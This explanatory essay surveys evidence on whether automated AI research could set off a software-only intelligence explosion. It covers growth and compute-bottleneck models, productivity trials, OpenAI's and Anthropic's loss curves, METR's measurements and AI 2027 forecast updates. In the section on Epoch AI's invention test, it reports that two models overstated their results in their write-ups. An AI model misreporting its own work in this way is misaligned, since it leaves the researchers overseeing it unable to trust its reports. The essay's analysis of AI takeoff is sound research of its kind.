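Ho and Whitfill think both the data and the model are too weak to settle the question. Counts of papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a feature of the transformer that owes much to computer vision. Data from AI companies leave out academic research. If academic effort has grown more slowly than the companies' effort, total research effort has grown less than the company data suggest, and the true $r$ is higher than estimated. Estimates of software progress usually assume a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up progress.

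Their more fundamental criticism is that Jones designed his equation for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but automated research might grow by several factors of ten within a few years. The equation also sets no hard limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Davidson and Houlden's $p$ reduces the benefit of extra researchers but never caps it, and they know of no good evidence for the size of this duplication effect. The equation therefore implies that infinitely many excellent researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, although they would still have to wait for their experiments to finish. Phil Trammell has proposed an equation that avoids this result because the current level of software limits how much a sudden increase in research can achieve, but it is harder to fit to data.

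Ho and Whitfill recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. They accept that some of the most useful tests would need as much compute as training a leading model. One commenter doubted that such experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and thought it would be more useful to study what still prevents AI from doing real research tasks, such as its difficulty learning continually.

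### More copies and better researchers

The growth model also treats a large number of weak researchers as equal to a few excellent ones. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinite copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) addresses this problem by dividing research into tasks. Here, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks.

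If AI becomes more efficient but not more capable, the tasks that still need people limit research output. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and people concentrate on the rest. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how well one task can substitute for another, even unlimited AI labour would raise output only about sixfold. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370-fold. But if AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the automated workforce does not grow.

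The model therefore has two versions of $r$:

$$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta}$$

When AI technology improves by 1 percent, efficiency rises by $\eta$ percent and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by $\mu$ percent. $\sigma$, which is between 0 and 1, measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. Progress keeps accelerating only if both $r_E$ and $r_C$ exceed 1. Unlike the earlier models, this one does not require AI to do every research task, as long as the human share shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

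Tadepalli estimated the returns for capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. The returns for efficiency come from earlier studies of algorithmic progress.

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency, $r_E$ | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Returns for capability, $r_C$ | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

Tadepalli's simulations produced runaway progress 49% of the time. This is close to the middle of Eth and Davidson's range, but the two results are not independent, because they rely on some of the same studies of software efficiency. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments.

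Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations, so the number of AI researchers a company can run looks like a tighter constraint than what those researchers can do. Efficiency is also the main source of uncertainty. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth ended in a runaway, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that growth differ by about a factor of ten.

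The speed of a runaway is just as uncertain. Doubling all the research ever done would eventually raise the pace of progress by only about 5% if $r$ is 1.07, but would almost triple it if $r$ is 2.52. The 5% increase is closer to the gradual handover Christiano described than to foom.

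## Whether limited compute would hold automated research back

To find out whether a new algorithm is better, researchers usually have to train models with it and compare the results, which takes chips. If a company replaces its staff with a million automated researchers but has no more chips than before, it may soon have far more ideas than it can test.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues against the objection that limited compute would hold automated research back, but treats it as the best objection to a software-only acceleration. Once automated researchers had made their experiments as efficient as possible, progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow down, because improvements get harder to find and each one takes more experiments than the last.

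The same chips also have to run the automated researchers and train the next model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these two uses as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside experiments and human labour.

### How well labour can replace compute

Economists often describe two inputs that work together with this formula:

$$Y = \left[a L^{\rho} + (1-a) K^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

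Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $L$ is research labour, $K$ is compute for experiments and $a$ is the weight on labour. $Y$, $L$ and $K$ all start at 1, their present level. The parameter $\rho$ sets how easily one input can replace the other. At $\rho = 1$, extra labour can fully make up for a shortage of compute. When $\rho$ is far below zero, more of one input is almost useless without more of the other.

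Suppose $a$ is 0.5, compute stays fixed and labour rises a thousandfold. If $\rho$ is −0.5, then $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to about 0.032 and

$$Y = (0.5 \times 0.032 + 0.5)^{-2} \approx 3.8$$

Even infinite labour would only reduce the labour term to zero, so $Y$ can never exceed $0.5^{-2} = 4$. As $\rho$ approaches zero, the formula tends to $L^{0.5}K^{0.5}$, which has no ceiling, and the same thousandfold rise in labour multiplies progress by about 32.

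| Pace of progress with compute fixed | *ρ* = −1 | *ρ* = −0.5 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* = −0.1 | *ρ* near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 3.8 | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 4.0 | 24 | 109 | 1,000 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 | none |

Epoch AI, whose argument Forethought quotes, borrowed its value from a study of US manufacturing that put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, at 0.7. This corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4 and a ceiling just under 6. Epoch AI concluded that a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient. Forethought had heard of economic estimates of $\rho$ from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and about 100.

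Progress would also slow near the ceiling, because research effort would stop growing while improvements kept getting harder to find. With the $\beta$ estimated for chess engines, each doubling of software would take about 40% longer than the one before.

### Opposite answers from the same companies

Evidence from washing machine factories may not apply to AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from the laboratories' own choices, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The more a company shifts towards compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the more easily compute and labour can replace each other.

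The estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58 when compute was measured in raw operations. Any value above 1 means there is no ceiling. The estimate fell to −0.10 when compute was measured in near-frontier experiments, meaning the number of training runs on the scale of a leading model that a company's research compute could support. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

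An invented example shows how the same behaviour can support both answers. Wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and the leading training run grows a hundredfold. A company buys 50 times as much research compute per researcher.

| | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | Falls tenfold | Rises tenfold |
| Units per researcher | Rise 50-fold | Fall by half |
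| Implied *σ* | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The company bought much more raw compute as it became cheaper. If compute is measured by the experiments it can run, however, the price rose tenfold and the company cut back by only half, which suggests that it could hardly do without them.

The data are not enough to determine which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a laboratory divides its compute, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, point out that the final training run is only the last step in developing a model, after many experiments and some models the company never releases.

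The first estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way, it fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, a $\sigma$ below 1 rules out endless acceleration unless improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They consider that exception implausible because it would let a fixed team of human researchers produce an explosion without any automation.

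### Smaller, better chosen and cheaper experiments

Forethought expects $\rho$ to lie between −0.2 and 0 in AI research, partly because it distrusts the economic estimates. These typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, whereas automation could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. These are good reasons to doubt that $\rho$ is low, but the case for a high value also depends on what automated researchers could do with the chips they have.

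Automated researchers short of compute could run smaller experiments. If each test took a thousandth of the compute, they could run a thousand times as many. According to Henry Josephson's guest post for Epoch AI, a key crux is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Some carry over badly. The transformer's advantage over older designs, for example, grows with scale, so small tests would understate it. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives a second example, mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. Researchers who could test only small models might have rejected both designs.

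Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two large language models and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Among those that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Barnett still concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow innovation dramatically. However, counting innovations gives each one equal weight, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that one or two matter far more than the others.

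Automated researchers could also choose their experiments better, by thinking harder about each design and stopping failures early. Forethought cites guesses from eight AI researchers about how fast progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times as fast. But this kind of gain has a limit. If nine in ten experiments teach a company nothing, avoiding all of them would speed up its research tenfold, and choosing better could not speed it up any further. Predicting which experiments will fail also takes a kind of judgement that models have improved at more slowly than programming.

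The third reply is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. This would remove the objection, because in the formula, output doubles whenever labour and experiments both double, whatever $\rho$ is.

Efficiency gains would not let a company run more experiments on the same chips if those experiments have to stay close to the frontier. The company would use the same gains to train a more capable leading model, and an experiment at a hundredth of that model's scale would take as many chips as before. Forethought answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world's chips could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

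That is strong evidence against the strictest form of the objection, but it doesn't show that compute was unimportant. The number of researchers was also growing over the same years. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data or from the few innovations that help more at larger scale. With a fixed stock of chips, the gains from those innovations would run out.

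Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year. It expects compute to matter little in the early stages and much more later. Its own formula makes the claim about the early stages less certain, because the result depends on $\rho$, which measures how easily labour can substitute for compute. A thousandfold rise in labour gives a 10-fold speed-up if $\rho$ is −0.2 and a 32-fold speed-up if it is near zero.

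### The months a training run takes

Even a company with enough chips for experiments has to train a new model before it can benefit from most improvements in pretraining. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) puts the time needed to train a leading model at about three months.

A company can shorten its training runs by using a doubling of training efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. In Forethought's median case, software has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which the company uses to halve training time. Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

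That calculation assumes training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also modelled a company that automates its research suddenly, when training still takes 100 days. The table shows how many months pass before ability becomes infinite in the model, although real software would reach a limit first.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace of research | 4.3 | 3 | 1.5 |
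|---|---|---|---|
| Without retraining | 8 months | 5 months | 1.3 months |
| With training runs that start at 30 days | 16 months | 10 months | 3.2 months |
| With training runs that start at 100 days | 27 months | 16 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining therefore slows the most abrupt takeoffs the most, because a company that crosses a threshold suddenly starts with a three-month wait, while one that automates its research gradually has time to shorten its training runs.

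Pretraining could delay progress less than Forethought's model implies, because better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running an AI model don't require new pretraining. But Forethought assumes that a company can finish training sooner by using more chips at once. If it can't, the delay could be much longer.

### Algorithms found with growing compute

Anthropic's recent record gives some support to both sides. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Nesov, replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), noted that the company's largest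 models may still have used more.

If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. Much of that went on serving customers, but the comparison shows that a final training run can use only a small part of a company's compute.

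Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers use compute to find the algorithms. But they don't resolve the objection. Anthropic's researchers made their discoveries while its compute budget was growing about fourfold a year, so nobody has yet seen what they would find with a fixed stock of chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

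$$L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

This equation implies that making researchers 3.5 times as productive doubles the pace of progress if compute stays the same. METR (2026) made the same guess in a July note on Anthropic. But the equation is the earlier formula with $\rho$ set to zero, which rules out a ceiling by assumption, so it can't be used to test for one.

### An experiment that would separate the two sides

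Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials similar to those Ho and Whitfill recommended. To show which side is right, a trial would have to vary each team's AI labour as well as its compute, and then use a much larger model to test the training methods the teams find. The formula gives these predictions for a team with fixed compute.

| Pace of progress | *ρ* = −0.5 | *ρ* = −0.2 | *ρ* near 0 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
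|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times the labour | 3.3 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |

A tenfold increase in labour would probably be too small, because ordinary variation between teams could hide the difference between 2.3 and 3.2. A hundredfold increase would be much more informative, and it is now practical because a company can run more copies of an AI. Some teams should also get a hundred times as much of both labour and compute. If they fall short of a hundredfold gain, the AIs are duplicating each other's work. Without this comparison, the organisers could mistake that duplication for a shortage of compute.

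The trial would also have to limit the size of some teams' experiments. If teams restricted to a thousandth of the final scale found methods that worked almost as well on the large model, research would not depend on near-frontier experiments. If their methods mostly stopped helping at full scale, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate would be the better guide.

Existing differences in compute between companies are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Having less compute makes it harder for the two Chinese companies to run experiments, but they can also learn from the leading companies' models and hire people who know how those companies work. They could therefore stay close behind even if original research needs a lot of compute.

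A company that cut its own research compute would provide a cleaner test. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving compute from capabilities research to other uses. They roughly estimate that capping such research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company starts at 64%, so the cap would leave it with just under a quarter of its research compute. With labour unchanged, progress would fall to about half its previous pace under Greenblatt's equation. If researchers can achieve nothing without a matching number of experiments, it would fall to about a quarter.

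Outsiders could check such a prediction only if companies disclosed how they use their chips. Anthropic published a first snapshot in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but companies have not yet released most of the data that would settle the question.

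## Whether the acceleration has begun

Models of a software-only acceleration begin with an AI that can do all of a company's research. No company has one yet, but if AI can speed up research at all, some of the effect should appear before full automation. Since 2025, researchers have looked for this early effect in how long programmers take to finish their work and how quickly new AI models improve.

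### Programmers who were slower with AI

In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

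The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20% of their time. This mistake matters outside the trial because some of the evidence from AI companies consists of employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools the following month. Programmers from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, but neither result was statistically distinguishable from zero. METR considered the figures unreliable because so many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helps most with such tasks, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

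### Why 90% of the code is not ten times the research

By 2026 companies were reporting far heavier use of AI. According to Infobae, Anthropic stated in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them writing code. If Claude takes over 90% of the writing, the engineer saves nine hours and can do the same work in 31. That is 1.3 times as much work per hour, even though Claude has automated nine tenths of one task. In general, if writing code takes up a share $s$ of the week, work per hour rises by a factor of

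$$\frac{1}{1-0.9s}$$

The last row of the table comes from putting the result into Greenblatt's equation, in which the pace of progress is proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55 when compute stays the same.

| Share of the week spent writing code | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work per hour | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 10 |
| Pace of software progress | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

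The example leaves out the time engineers spend checking Claude's code, which would reduce the gain, and work that becomes worthwhile only once code takes little effort to write, which would increase it. The 45-fold increase in code suggests that engineers do a lot of this extra work, but the amount of code doesn't show how valuable that work is.

Anthropic's broader measure covers research and development as a whole. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If people had spent no time on that 26%, they could have done about 1.35 times as much work. The growth over six months is more striking than the level, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and outsiders can't check how consistent the ratings were.

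Such figures can mislead. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code too, yet the company had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

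In an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, the head of DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. His statement and the October report could both be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to stay on its old trend. But the October report is better evidence about speed, because it compares one index over time, while the interview gives an executive's judgement.

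### A test of invention

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested a harder part of research by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent one devised by people. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved 15% and 2% of its gain, and overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

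This is one test of one method, and it will be hard to repeat with later models because published methods soon enter their training data. It is still relevant to takeoff speed because Gundlach and colleagues found that two innovations account for most of the measured gain in efficiency. If models can't make such discoveries, people will still be needed for the most valuable part of the work. But AI could speed up research considerably by running the experiments that people design.

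### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released the strongest new evidence, its record of pretraining loss since GPT-3.5. The graph shows loss, also called log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use loss to compare models and agree on safety standards.

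*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI had listed, leaving out an unreleased one. The best fit has a break in February 2026, after which loss falls 7.1 times as fast.

| | 2022 to early 2026 | After February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in loss per year | 0.022 | 0.156 |
| Yearly rise in the typical probability given to the correct token | 2% | 17% |

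By these lines, loss fell more in the nine months to November 2026 than in the three years before February. Ordinary scaling would have produced the opposite pattern. In the basic scaling law, if effective compute multiplies by $g$ each year, loss falls at the rate

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \alpha\,(L - L_\infty)\ln g$$

Loss falls more slowly as it nears its floor. For it to fall seven times as fast at the same level of loss, $\ln g$ must be seven times as large, so the yearly growth factor for effective compute has to rise from $g$ to $g^7$.

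| Yearly growth in effective compute before the break | 1.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth needed afterwards | 3.6-fold | 17-fold | 128-fold | 10 million-fold |

Across the industry, effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year. OpenAI can't have gone from that to ten million-fold, so it is more likely that its pretraining had barely advanced before 2026. The losses of its models fit this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. Part of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to a level it had already reached, at greater expense, with GPT-4.5.

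In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) offers an explanation of the break that doesn't require AI systems to be doing research. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements its staff had accumulated, and then used its spare computing power for a few larger runs. gw isn't certain that this happened, but thinks any competing explanation has to be better supported than this one.

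Better data could also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Since OpenAI measures loss on code, it could also have lowered the loss by putting more code in the training mix. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists the amount of code among the routine choices that may still bring gains. He wants the graph redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from using more compute.

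Some of the break may come from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, and loss per token goes up even when the model predicts the text equally well. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the early part of its curve looks flatter than it should. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the whole shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

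Anthropic's record makes it less likely that a problem specific to OpenAI is the full explanation. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the curve includes three unreleased models, and that the November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher ability score than Anthropic's best public model. One model can't establish a new trend, but this one shows that a second company made a large gain in the same year.

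Neither record isolates AI's contribution. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those discoveries. That forecast would be odd if he thought AI had already caused most of the fall in 2026.

### What the break means for each side

A supporter of Christiano's 2021 view can treat the break as a company catching up after a failure. OpenAI improved its loss over a series of models, and a rival made progress too. But anyone who extended OpenAI's curve in January 2026 would have badly underestimated the improvement over the next nine months, even though loss was supposed to be the most predictable quantity in the field.

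Yudkowsky commented on the graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He had made the same objection about GPT-3, and it still holds. However, the break is poor evidence for a threshold in ability. If general intelligence appeared suddenly at a certain loss, a fall this fast would have been a good chance to see it, but broad measures of ability did not jump.

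Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for that mismatch. Epoch AI's index and METR's own index show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss, perhaps because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, as Lorica notes, but they scored 127 and 149 on ability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

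In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress the loss curve misses for models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, ability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether the leading companies' models behave similarly, but if they do, the loss curve misses about half of their progress.

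### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, whatever the cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined data on unreleased models. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

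METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

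METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Including other companies' models in the public evidence lowers the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

In late 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. When progress on Epoch AI's index doubled in speed in 2024, the change came from OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's continued to improve at their old rate. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. Each company has therefore had one doubling, and nobody credits AI agents with OpenAI's.

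METR's finding that other factors played a part in late 2025 is consistent with a single delayed gain. Such a gain should produce one steeper line, so a further bend during 2026 would count against this explanation. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, but that increase is too small to show whether the line bent once or is still bending.

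### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The *AI 2027* forecasters changed their minds several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, largely because time horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. The forecasts hardly moved in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

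METR's assessment changed the forecasts much more. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They define its arrival as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, the soonest forecast had been Kokotajlo's, which gave a 50% chance of arrival before 2029. The November update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

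Their main reason is the size of the speed-up. They calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. In August, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. The speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although progress on the scenario's other measures had been slower than predicted. Under Greenblatt's equation, a 1.7-fold speed-up with unchanged compute would require researchers to be about 2.6 times as productive.

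The forecasters then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch AI index | July or December 2027 |
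| Davidson's simple model, if a software-only acceleration happens | Some time in 2027 |
| The project's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the dates is weaker support than it looks, because several of the methods use the same reports from Anthropic. The second method depends on the kind of self-assessment that misled METR's programmers. The full model also gives later dates if the speed-up was already 1.2-fold in May, because that would mean it was growing less abruptly. The forecasters published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

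The result depends mostly on the estimate that overall progress is 1.7 times as fast. If the true speed-up is 1.4, the figure that includes every company, and AI still accounts for 80% of it, then AI makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. That is at the top of the range that, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected for 2026, and it would give little reason to change forecasts much.

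If the estimate is right, the acceleration resembles the gradual handover that Christiano described in 2021, in which AI becomes the main source of progress when the field is moving about twice as fast as before. Yudkowsky's reactor analogy helps estimate how much warning remains. If human researchers are the steady source of neutrons, a 1.2-fold speed-up corresponds to a multiplication factor of 0.17 and a 1.7-fold speed-up to 0.41. If the factor rose by that much between May and November and continued at the same rate, it would reach 1 around the start of 2028. Both starting figures are guesses, but they show that a smooth acceleration can leave people little more than a year to respond.

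Tom Davidson thinks the evidence supports earlier automation more strongly than it supports runaway progress afterwards. His *Updates from METR report* (2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI provides more research labour, that labour increases total research effort, and that effort makes AI more capable. He now considers the first step much stronger than he used to, and the third a bit stronger.

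He changed his mind least about the second step, where limited compute could hold research back. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. But its compute was still growing, and a doubling is consistent with a ceiling at, say, four times the old pace, which would leave room for only one more doubling.
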